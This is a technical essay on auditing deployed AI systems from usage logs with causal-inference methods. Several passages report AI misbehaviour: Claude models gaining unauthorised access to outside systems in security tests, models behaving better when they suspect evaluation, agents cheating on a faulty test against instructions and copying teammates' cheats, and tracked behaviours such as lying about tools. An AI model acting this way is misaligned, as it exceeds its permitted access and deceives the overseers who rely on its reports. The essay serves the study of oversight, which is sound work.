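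Repeat users and uncertainty about the detection rate, s, both weaken the limit. An auditor can estimate s by planting known examples in the log and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 10 of 20, s could be from about 27% to 73%, and at 27% the limit rises from 6 to 11 per million. Planted examples may also be easier to spot than real ones, because they include only the kinds that somebody thought of.

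The formula doesn't account for records that nobody searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The automated search that chose the transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the omitted set, which a detection rate for the 141,000 could not have accounted for.

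Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. With only four known incidents to test the search, its detection rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate it could have missed up to four more incidents of the same kind. All four also came from tests built by one partner with the same faulty setup, so they are weak evidence about how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

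A classifier that isn't running detects nothing, which can be mistaken for an absence of harmful use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. An auditor who sees a month without detections should ask for proof that the classifier was running.

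### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a claim of this type. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful tendencies across many situations) that the company doesn't know about, partly because its own assessment didn't reveal any. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the broader conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

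In the formula's terms, they agreed that p was probably small but didn't trust s, so the lack of findings did little to persuade them. The formula also assumes that a search misses cases at random. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would violate that assumption, because it would lower the detection rate for the cases that matter. The Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

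Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In an invented example, a reader of the public version might assume that monitoring catches 80% of cases, and someone who had seen the withheld examples might assume 20%. If a search of a million records found no cases, the upper limit on the rate of cases would be about 4 per million under the first assumption and 15 per million under the second. If 20% were correct, the public reader's limit would be about four times too low despite correct arithmetic.

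The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they couldn't search any logs themselves. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. But veto power can cause selection bias among reviews, because the public never sees the ones a company blocks.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, was conducted under better terms. METR received extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

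Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing such claims is premature, because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. That fairly describes most statements that a search found nothing. A company could make such a statement checkable by publishing which records it searched, how many it left out, how many planted cases the search caught and who chose those cases.

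## Models that change, populations that shift and effects that spread

Even when studies of AI assign people at random, they often lack two things that drug trials usually have: a treatment that stays the same throughout and a control group that it doesn't affect. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had measured how access to a language model changes people's performance. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, yet the experts described models that changed during a study, control groups that could easily get hold of AI, and users whose skill with it kept growing. An auditor working from a deployment log has all these problems and no random assignment.

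### One name, many treatments

Consistency requires "the new model" to refer to one version of the system, or to several versions with the same effect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change without changing a model's name, including the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see), safety classifiers, tools, routing, and how much computation each reply gets. DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. All nine providers in the study also offered dated or numbered names. But only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to, and none gave outsiders a way to link a reply to the safety evaluation of the exact model that produced it.

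A model's behaviour may change even when its dated name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. In 2025 the model gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names. A year later that difference was zero. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single one passed the strictest test. A further run five weeks later showed no detectable change. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or altered how it served it, and the 2025 records don't show which model replied.

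Users can also get different versions on the same day. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) shows what an analyst can still learn when a treatment comes in several versions. Let Y(a, k) be the outcome under treatment a in version k. If Y(a, k) is the same for every version, the variation is harmless for that outcome, though it may still matter for others. For example, a change in formatting might not affect how many bugs a programmer fixes but might well affect the ratings.

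If the versions do differ, two effects are still well defined. One is the effect of a particular version:

E[Y(1, k)] − E[Y(0, k′)]

To estimate it, the auditor needs to know which version handled each request and must adjust for whatever influenced both the version and the outcome. The other is the effect of the treatment under whatever rule assigns the versions:

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

Here K(a) is the version that a request would get under treatment a. The auditor does not need a record of versions but must also adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and the version, even if it has no other connection to the outcome.

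VanderWeele and Hernán's example has two surgeons and two health plans, each covering half the patients. Without surgery, 50% of patients do well, compared with 70% under the first surgeon and 90% under the second. On one plan, 20% of patients have surgery, and 58% of those get the better surgeon. On the other, 60% have surgery, but only 28% of those get the better surgeon. If everyone had surgery, 43% would get the better surgeon and 78.6% would do well, so the effect of surgery is 28.6 percentage points. Simply comparing patients who had surgery with those who didn't gives 27.1 points, because three-quarters of those who had surgery were on the plan that mostly used the weaker surgeon.

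This result qualifies the advice to leave out variables that affect only the choice of model. The auditor can safely ignore an app version that changed the default model if the model is the same for everyone who uses it. If the app version also determines which system prompt the model gets, the auditor has to adjust for the app version.

### Treating the release policy as the treatment

When a log doesn't record versions, an auditor can often estimate only the effect of the vendor's release policy. Suppose an old model succeeds on 70% of requests. On 1 October the vendor launches a new model that succeeds on 80%, and in the middle of the month it switches to a cheaper version under the same name, which succeeds on 66%. If the two versions handle equal numbers of similar requests, the success rate for October is 73%. Moving to the new model in October therefore raised success by 3 points,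 but neither version had that effect, and a customer who moves in November will lose 4 points. A daily chart would reveal the drop here, but not if the vendor had moved users over gradually.

Paskov and colleagues say that a trial keeps its internal validity if an update reaches all participants alike, but that different participants getting different versions at the same time threatens it. That seems too pessimistic if the claim is about the release policy. VanderWeele and Hernán show that random assignment still gives the right average effect, because nothing can then influence both the treatment and the version, although the effect can't be attributed to any one version. They add that "treatment is better than control" always refers to the current rules for assigning versions. A rarely used version of the old model, perhaps one with better tools, might still beat every version of the new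 one.

One could object that every treatment varies in some way. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* makes this argument about epidemiology and concludes that researchers should say which variations an estimate combines and how they are likely to differ. For AI, an auditor can measure some of this. *RADE* (2026) proposes a drift statistic, the share of a fixed set of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently:

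D = P(outcome type under version t ≠ outcome type under version t+1)

The outcome types might be answering, refusing and passing the request to a person. If D is 0.5%, the update can't have changed the refusal rate on those requests by more than half a percentage point, because requests that both versions handled the same way don't contribute to the difference. As *RADE* notes, D misses changes in what an answer contains. D also includes random variation, so it could be 3% even if the update changed nothing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of GPT models found that a single version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

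Redefining the estimand in terms of a release policy makes a claim about October valid, but doesn't support reliable conclusions about November. A claim about a particular version requires a different study design. The experts wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label both models and configurations, and give researchers secure access to old versions. If nobody recorded the versions and the provider has since retired them, no analysis can recover their separate effects.

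### The same risks among different users

An overall rate can rise sharply without anyone's risk changing. Suppose 1% of the people who use a chatbot for companionship come to harm, compared with 0.1% of other users.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship users, as a share of all users | 5% | 15% |
| Harm rate among companionship users | 1% | 1% |
| Harm rate among other users | 0.1% | 0.1% |
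| Overall harm rate | 0.145% | 0.235% |

The overall rate rises by 62%, and the model hasn't changed at all.

The remedy is to standardise, which means applying each period's rates to one fixed population:

standardised rate in period t = Σ P\*(w) × (rate among users of kind w in period t)

P\* is the fixed mix of users. If P\* is set to the earlier period's mix, the standardised rate is 0.145% in both periods. Suppose a new model had also cut each group's risk by a fifth. The overall rate would still have risen from 0.145% to 0.188%, so the improvement would have looked like a 30% deterioration, whereas the standardised rate would have fallen to 0.116%.

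The choice of population can determine whether the new model raises or lowers the overall harm rate. Suppose instead that the new model lowers the harm rate from 1% to 0.8% for companionship users and raises it from 0.1% to 0.12% for everyone else. The overall rate then rises by about 6% with the earlier mix of users and falls by about 6% with the later mix. The auditor should therefore name the population in the plan, before seeing the rates.

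Standardising is also the wrong choice for some claims. A regulator who wants to know how many people are being harmed should look at the 62% rise. If a warmer new model attracted the extra companionship users, the change in the mix of users is one of the release's effects, and standardising would remove it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses the standard terms data drift, for a change in the mix of inputs, and concept drift, for a change in the relation between inputs and desired outputs. Standardising corrects for data drift, but only in characteristics that the log records. If the newer companionship users are lonelier than the earlier ones and the log doesn't show it, the harm rate within that group will rise and auditors will wrongly attribute the increase to the model.

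### Carrying an estimate to new users

Customers usually want to know what a model would do for them, not for the people already in the log. Statisticians call this transporting an estimate, and the formula has the same form:

effect in the new population = Σ P<sub>new</sub>(w) × (effect on cases of kind w)

In the router example, the large model gained 5 points on easy requests and 10 on hard ones. For a new customer whose requests are 80% hard, the predicted gain is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 points. The prediction assumes that a hard request from this customer benefits as much as a hard request in the log, and that the log holds every kind of request the customer sends. If the customer works in a language that nobody in the log used, there is no measured gain for those requests to put into the formula.

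The treatment has to be the same too. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that variations in a treatment can affect transport in ways that are hard to predict. Its example is "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early and those who continue for at least three months, whether or not they supplement with other milk. Similarly, "using the new model" might mean using it with company documents at one firm and without them at another.

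Users' skill also changes over time, which complicates an audit even when the users are the same people. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices would probably gain little from a model but might succeed with it after six months of learning. An auditor can partly allow for this by including experience among the characteristics w. Another expert pointed out that safety decisions often depend on how well people will use a model a few years after its launch. An auditor cannot estimate that by reweighting today's log, because it contains no users with that much experience.

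What people would use instead of the model also changes. One expert noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over autocomplete. As AI spreads into ordinary software, a "no AI" baseline comes to describe hardly anyone's situation.

### When everyone gets the new model at once

A full replacement leaves the auditor with a comparison of before and after, which mixes two things:

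after − before = effect of the new model + (old model's rate after launch − old model's rate before launch)

The first rate in the brackets is missing because no request could reach the old model after the launch, so positivity fails. Standardising removes the part of the bracketed difference due to recorded changes in the users. An analyst can also extend the trend from before the launch, but must then assume that the trend continued.

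If the claim is about what the model writes, replaying the later requests on the old model can supply the missing rate. This requires the old model to still be available, and a year after auditing four models, Facchini could no longer access three of them in the same way. If the outcome depends on how users react, nothing in the log can supply the missing rate. The vendor would have had to release the new model in stages, so that some users stayed on the old one for a while.

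### Cheating that spreads between agents

Interference, where one unit's treatment affects another's outcome, is easy to produce among AI agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

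Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater but didn't randomise which agents had cheating neighbours after that, so the gap may partly reflect other things that neighbouring agents had in common. For example, seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test also led some agents to cheat. Experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw provide stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when the record held a single accepted cheat, compared with 9% when it held none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in 84 attempts.

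These results show that a single agent is a poor unit for an audit. Testing agents in isolation would have given a cheating rate of 7%, far below the rate in teams. Comparing two versions inside the same teams can also mislead. Suppose a new version sometimes invents cheats, while the old version only copies them. Both might cheat 44% of the time in mixed teams, so the audit would find no difference between them, even though the rate might be 2% in teams without the new version.

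Audits of safeguards need the same care. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record, where almost all were marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. An auditor who scored the reviewer one submission at a time would miss this later cheating.

Agents in a network influence one another, so the sample size changes too. Twelve networks provide at most 12 independent observations, however many agents they contain. Results can also depend heavily on the task. For example, no agent broke the rule on the second problem that Vaid gave the networks.

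### Effects on whole teams

If anyone in a team of ten can affect anyone else, each person has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes, one for each way of assigning the treatment within the team. To simplify, analysts usually assume that effects spread within a team but not between teams, and that only the share of colleagues treated matters. In an invented example, a company gives a coding assistant to nobody, half or all of each team.

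| Share of the team with the assistant | Bugs fixed per person with it | Bugs fixed per person without it | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| All | 28 | – | 28 |

In the half-equipped teams, people with the assistant fix only 2 more bugs than their colleagues, because the colleagues borrow its solutions. This difference is the direct effect. The colleagues fix 4 more bugs than they would in a team without the assistant, which is the spillover effect. Equipping the whole team increases the number of bugs fixed per person by 8. An experiment that randomly assigned the assistant to individuals within teams would estimate the direct effect, but a manager deciding whether to buy the assistant for everyone needs to know the effect of equipping the whole team.

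To handle interference, the auditor has to redefine the effect at the team level and usually change the design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising units that match the way effects spread, such as whole classes or teams. With a log, the auditor can compare teams that adopted the assistant with teams that didn't, adjusting for what led them to adopt it. This may reduce a million records to 200 teams and make the confidence intervals much wider.

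The log also has to show who belongs to which team. Influence between team members is easier to study in agents than in people, because people also talk to each other in conversations that no log records. In Vaid's experiments the shared record was a file that agents opened with a tool, so a log of tool calls could show which agents had seen a cheat before cheating.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish these spillovers from contamination, in which people in the control group use AI directly. One expert noted that patients denied a trial drug probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas anyone with internet access can find a chatbot. The experts suggested remedies including monitoring, restricted laptops, and an amnesty after the study for people who admit they used AI. In a vendor's log, someone who uses a rival's product looks like a non-user, which will usually make the estimated effect of using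 AI too small.

Sometimes an auditor has no separate groups to compare. For example, OpenAI retrained the GPT-5 router on signals such as users switching models, so one user's switch could affect which model another user got later. When any user can affect any other, the auditor has to go back to comparing the whole system before and after a change.

### When people act on the findings

Publishing an audit can change the behaviour that the auditor measured. Suppose 4% of an assistant's answers contain a serious error and users catch half of these, so 2% of answers do damage. A new version cuts the error rate to 2%. After an audit confirms this, users who read it check less carefully and catch only a tenth of the errors. The share of answers that do damage is now 1.8%, only a tenth lower than before, even though the audit was right that errors had halved.

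Acting on a finding can also make it impossible to check again. If an audit shows that the large model is better on hard requests, the company will probably send it all of them, and the next log will then contain no hard requests handled by the small model. Frauen and colleagues describe models, users and tasks changing in response to one another in this way, which makes old records less like future use.

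A problem can also move to an outcome the auditor isn't measuring. Facchini cites research on ride-hailing, where earlier studies had found that drivers discriminated in which requests they accepted. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers no longer found discrimination at that stage but found it in cancellations after the driver had accepted. A similar shift appears in Facchini's own data. When DeepSeek's 2025 model chose to invest, it gave founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than others. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement in its successor, which gave these founders only about €9,000 more but was much more likely to fund them in the first place.

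Facchini concludes that the evidence from an audit expires when the provider changes the model, even if the bias persists. All 16 of the study's runs, on models from five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations, so in this task at least, the direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, whereas providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before changing or retiring a model.

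Facchini therefore wants changes to the model, rather than fixed dates, to trigger a new audit. Abraham and Bucknall likewise propose triggers based on changes in a system's capabilities, behaviour or components. But the rise in companionship users would not set off such triggers, since nothing about the model changed, so an auditor also needs to check the mix of users at regular intervals.

Stating the period a result covers makes it accurate as a record of that period, and repeating the audit keeps it up to date. A single audit cannot reliably predict what people will do after reading it. Repeating a study is easier with logs than with trials. The experts told Paskov and colleagues that testing a newer model means recruiting a new group of participants. With logs, an auditor can run the same code on next month's data, provided the vendor still records the same fields.

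## Getting random variation from a running system

Some designs do not rely on exchangeability, the assumption that is hardest to defend in most log studies, because they use variation that has little or nothing to do with the users. For example, an auditor can send a stored prompt to any model that is still running, a model picks its words partly at random, and a company may launch a feature in one country before another.

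### Replaying stored prompts

Replay is the easiest of these designs to run. The auditor sends the same stored prompts to two models, with the same settings and documents, and compares the replies. Neither model gets harder prompts than the other, so the comparison has no confounding. This may be enough to audit a claim about what a model writes.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI replays conversations to predict a model's behavior before releasing it. They take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keep everything up to a certain point, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Ordinary safety tests predict these rates poorly, partly because they don't resemble real use and models can often tell that they are being tested.

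OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in this way, across models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers looked at behaviours whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which excludes a fall from 1% to 0.8%. Replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. Few methods for analysing logs get such a direct test, but predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size. The conversations also came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and those users may differ from the rest.

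Outside auditors rarely have access to recent conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on the public WildChat collection. Five recent models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 conversations, and the researchers compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in real use. They caution that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures, or may bring them out at different rates. The sample is also far too small to compare models on rare behaviours, because a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear only about once per model.

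Replay works best for the first reply in a conversation. Suppose the old model makes a mistake in its second reply and the user complains. If the auditor replays the conversation from the complaint, the new model has to respond to a mistake it might never have made. Replay also doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new model's reply, and predicting that reaction from the log would bring back the bias that arises because people choose models that suit their taste.

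### Adding a small experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis use a small randomised experiment to learn how people react to replies. Their causal graph has five variables:

- X is the context, meaning the prompt and anything else the model receives.
- U is the user's unrecorded state, such as taste or skill.
- A is the model.
- M is the reply.
- Y is the outcome, a score from 0 to 1.

In the graph, the context X and the user's unrecorded state U affect the choice of model A, X and A affect the reply M, and X, M and U affect the score Y. The graph has no arrow from U to M, so the user's unrecorded state doesn't change what a given model writes in a given context. It also has no arrow from A to Y, so the model affects the score only through its reply. This second assumption would be false if users rated a model higher because they saw its famous name, or lower because it took longer to reply.

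The result relies on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The experiment assigns models at random | Participants leave when they get a model they dislike |
| A2 | Replay produces replies as the live model would, and only kinds that also occur in the experiment | The vendor has changed the model |
| A3 | The same user would score the same reply to the same prompt in the same way everywhere | People rate more carefully in an experiment |
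| A4 | Given the context and the model, the reply doesn't depend on U | The model remembers earlier chats that the log lacks |
| A5 | The experiment has the same mix of contexts as the population of interest | The company experiments only on short prompts |

Let r(x, m) be the average score in the experiment when the context is x and the reply is m. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that

q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the replies M that model a gives to x

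μ(a) = average of q(X, a) over contexts

Here q(x, a) is how well model a would do in context x, and μ(a) is how well it would do overall.

The proof begins with the experiment, where the choice of model is unrelated to U (A1). The reply depends only on the context, the model and chance (A4), so it is also unrelated to U among people with the same context. The people who received reply m are therefore a fair sample of everyone with context x, and r(x, m) is the average score there would be if all of them had received m. By A3, the same holds in ordinary use. Replay shows how often model a writes each reply (A2), so averaging r over the replays gives q. Averaging q over contexts then gives μ (A5), and no step uses the log.

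An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Half of users are enthusiasts, who approve of 95% of replies that cite sources and 85% of replies that don't. The other half are sceptics, whose approval rates are 75% and 65%. The new model cites sources in 70% of replies and the old one in 40%. Enthusiasts choose the new model 80% of the time and sceptics choose it 20% of the time.

| Method | New model | Old model | Difference |
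|---|---|---|---|
| Raw approval in the log | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| Replay, with replies scored from the log | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4 points |
| Replay, with replies scored from the experiment | 82% | 79% | 3 points |

The last row is correct. In the experiment, people approve of 85% of replies with sources and 75% of the others, so the new model's value is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 = 82. Replay removes most of the bias even when the auditor scores the replies from the log. Some bias remains because enthusiasts received more of the replies with sources in the log.

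If the experiment includes both models, random assignment already identifies the average score of each, although Jin and Syrgkanis say that identification requires both replay and the experiment. In that case, replay adds precision. With 1,000 ratings, a direct comparison of the two models has a margin of error of 4.9 points. The scoring rule uses every rating, whichever model wrote the reply, to estimate how people react to sources, and this cuts the margin to 1.5 points. The gain is this large only because sources are the only thing that affects ratings in the example. Real replies differ in many ways, so the auditor has to fit a model of r, which will have errors.

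### What the log adds

After the experiment and replay have identified the answer, the log can still make the estimate more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six families of estimator by their regret, which is how far the model an estimator recommends for a task falls short of the best model for that task. The last column shows how much higher each family's regret was than that of the best family in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings of a summarisation test.

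| Family | How it learns the scoring rule | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | From the experiment alone | 8.8% |
| OBS-Only | From the log alone | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compressed description of replies from the log, then scores it with the experiment | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Fits the rule to the log, then corrects it with the experiment | 7.9% |
| CVCI | Fits one rule to both, and uses the experiment to decide how much the log counts | 4.8% |
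| CVCI-Residual | Fits the rule to the log, then uses both to correct it | 24.0% |

The test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarisation systems. An AI judge scored one stored summary for each pairing of article and system. Four invented user types gave different weights to qualities such as faithfulness and conciseness. Jin and Syrgkanis then drew artificial logs and experiments from the stored scores.

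With 2,000 log records, enlarging the experiment from 20 ratings to 200 cut EXP-Only's regret from 0.0170 to 0.0121, while CVCI's stayed at 0.0128. The log seemed to help with 20 ratings and hardly matter with 200, but even the benefit with 20 is uncertain. EXP-Only ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 when the log had 2,000 records and 0.0140 when it had 20,000. That difference of 0.0030 is presumably noise, and it is not much smaller than the 0.0042 by which CVCI beat EXP-Only with 20 ratings and the smaller log.

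An auditor usually needs each model's average score rather than a recommendation for each article, and the methods rank differently on that task. Representation-EXP gave the worst recommendations but had the smallest typical error on the averages, 0.020 compared with 0.048 for CVCI and 0.084 for EXP-Only. Adding a doubly robust correction reduced the error of OBS-Only from 0.048 to 0.039 but nearly doubled that of EXP-Only, to 0.161. A correction based on a few hundred randomised ratings can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

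The second test used real software issues and stored patches from coding agents. The outcome combined whether a patch fixed the issue with how tidy it was, meaning how small, local and focused. When only tidiness counted, Representation-EXP's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. The regrets were equal when fixing the issue had a weight of about 0.25, and at full weight Representation-EXP's regret was 0.0415 higher. The compressed description captured how tidy a patch was but little about whether it worked. Similarly, a log of style ratings won't help much in auditing a claim about whether a system solves problems.

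Both tests resampled stored outputs, so they provide little evidence about the size of the hidden bias in a real log. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised evaluation.

The theorem covers only a single reply from a model that keeps no memory of the user. In a longer chat, someone who likes concise prose will ask for a shorter answer, so the next reply depends on the user's taste and A4 fails. An auditor can still assign whole conversations to models at random and compare the outcomes directly, but can't use replay to make the comparison more precise.

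### Tiny experiments in ordinary use

Companies could get some randomisation without running an experiment, according to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* by Athey, Imbens and Ji. Like Kireyev's study of refusals, their method relies on the randomness in how a chatbot words its replies. They treat each chat as a "micro experiment" on one person. To use this randomness, the company has to log one reply it could have shown but didn't, and the probability of showing that reply relative to the one it did show.

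Suppose a company wants to know whether users like replies that contain facts. Half of its 20,000 chats are about homework and half are about relationships.

| | Homework | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies that contain facts | 90% | 10% |
| Users satisfied if the reply contains facts | 90% | 50% |
| Users satisfied if it doesn't | 90% | 60% |

Factual replies don't change satisfaction in homework chats, and they lower it by 10 points in relationship chats. Yet they seem to raise it by 23 points in the log, where 86% of users are satisfied with factual replies and 63% with other replies.

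Now suppose the company draws a second reply for each chat and stores it without showing it. On each topic, 900 chats have a factual reply shown and a non-factual one stored, and another 900 have the reverse. Only chance decided which reply came first, so the two groups are comparable. Satisfaction is 70% in the first group and 75% in the second. The difference of −5 points is the true average effect of showing a factual reply in these chats.

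Athey, Imbens and Ji call this estimand the conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, or C-TACE. For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, and two replies equally likely to be shown, it is

E[Y | shown reply has it, unshown reply lacks it] − E[Y | shown reply lacks it, unshown reply has it]

The formula works even if nobody recorded the topic, because both groups contain the same mix of topics. It leaves out chats where the two replies are alike in this feature. In the example, those chats make up 82% of the log, so the method needs many chats.

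If the system chose between two candidates with unequal odds, the analyst weights each outcome by 1 divided by the probability of the choice made. Athey, Imbens and Ji suggest getting these odds by requesting two replies from a model and comparing their probabilities. But if the second reply is a fresh draw from the same model, the two replies were equally likely to come in either order, even if one was much less probable than the other. The odds are then even, and weighting by the replies' own probabilities would introduce a bias.

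Where a log has no stored alternatives, the analyst can replay each prompt to estimate how often the model produces a factual reply. One method is to replay the prompt until the kind of reply that the user saw has appeared, say, five times. If that takes 20 attempts, the weight is 20 ÷ 5 = 4. This weight is exactly right on average, whereas fixing the number of attempts in advance makes it slightly too large on average. The replays must use the same model that wrote the original replies. The analyst can check this by comparing the replays with the log. For example, among prompts where 30% of replays are factual, about 30% of the replies that users saw should be factual too. A clear mismatch suggests that the vendor has changed the model or its settings.

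The unshown reply also provides a placebo test, because a reply nobody saw can't have affected anyone's satisfaction. In the example, among users who saw a factual reply, 90% are satisfied if the unshown one was also factual and 70% if it wasn't. The 20-point gap is due to confounding, since a factual unshown reply is a sign that the chat was about homework.

Because of the feature bundling that Fresh and Shin describe, the C-TACE includes the effects of other features that vary with factual content. If factual replies are also longer, the −5 points could consist of a gain of 2 points from the facts and a loss of 7 from the extra length. Telling the model to include facts without writing more would then help, even though the C-TACE is negative. The C-TACE measures only what would happen if the company always showed the more factual of the two replies. Athey, Imbens and Ji also consider it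 the relevant quantity for a company that wants to steer its system towards a feature. It may mislead such a company, since a new instruction could change a reply's length and tone differently from how they vary by chance.

The method has no published results from real users yet. Athey, Imbens and Ji illustrate it with a linear model of people who read pitches for loans. They calculate that the comparison within pairs stays correct when the system picks pitches according to a trait the analyst can't see, while a regression that adjusts for the visible traits becomes biased. The method also can't compare an old model with a new one unless the system chooses at random which one replies. For that comparison, they propose an A/B test in which both models prepare a reply, the system sends one at random for the user to rate, and the other is also kept.

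### A staggered launch at Change.org

Companies often launch a product in some places before others. That isn't random, but the places that wait can serve as a comparison group. The usual method, difference-in-differences, estimates

effect = (change where the product launched) − (change where it didn't)

Lasting differences between the places cancel out. The remaining assumption, called parallel trends, is that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places if nobody had got the product.

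Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, applied this method to Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. The site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October 2023, about eleven weeks before writers in Australia. The main analysis covers 279,131 petitions from those eleven weeks and from 65 weeks before any testing began. For each country c and week t, the researchers fitted

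Y = country effect + week effect + β × (1 if country c had the tool in week t) + error

where β is the effect of access to the tool. They measured access and not use, because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. By their own classifier's estimate, 68% of petitions in the launch countries were AI-written in the last of these weeks, compared with 28% in Australia, where people could still use other AI tools.

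| Outcome | Before the tool | Effect of access (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +54 (47 to 60) |
| Median reading level, in school grades | 8 | +1.5 (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.24 | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | – | −2.5 points (−6.4 to 1.3) |

The tool made petitions longer, more complex and more alike, but not more successful. The interval for comments rules out a gain of more than 1.3 points, but leaves open whether the tool did harm. Human raters scored petitions from after the launch higher for writing and persuasiveness. A vendor would therefore have had good evidence to claim that its tool produces better petitions, but not that it wins them more support.

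Corpus and colleagues checked the assumption in several ways. Trends in Australia and the other countries didn't differ detectably before the launch. A weighted combination of countries that also included New Zealand and India gave results consistent with the main analysis. The number of people writing petitions didn't change detectably, which counts against the idea that the tool attracted weaker writers.

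The main analysis has only one comparison country, so anything else that affected Australian petitions that autumn could look like an effect of the tool. For example, Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023. The researchers repeated the analysis separately for petitions on civic and other topics, which helps address the concern about the referendum. But even thousands of petitions from one country aren't enough to estimate how much countries drift apart by chance.

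The evidence from people who wrote two petitions is weaker than it first appears. Among those who gained access in between, the odds of a comment were 25% lower for the second petition, but they were also 18% lower among people who never had access and 34% lower among people who had it both times. Success on a first petition is partly luck, so second petitions tend to do worse regardless of access.

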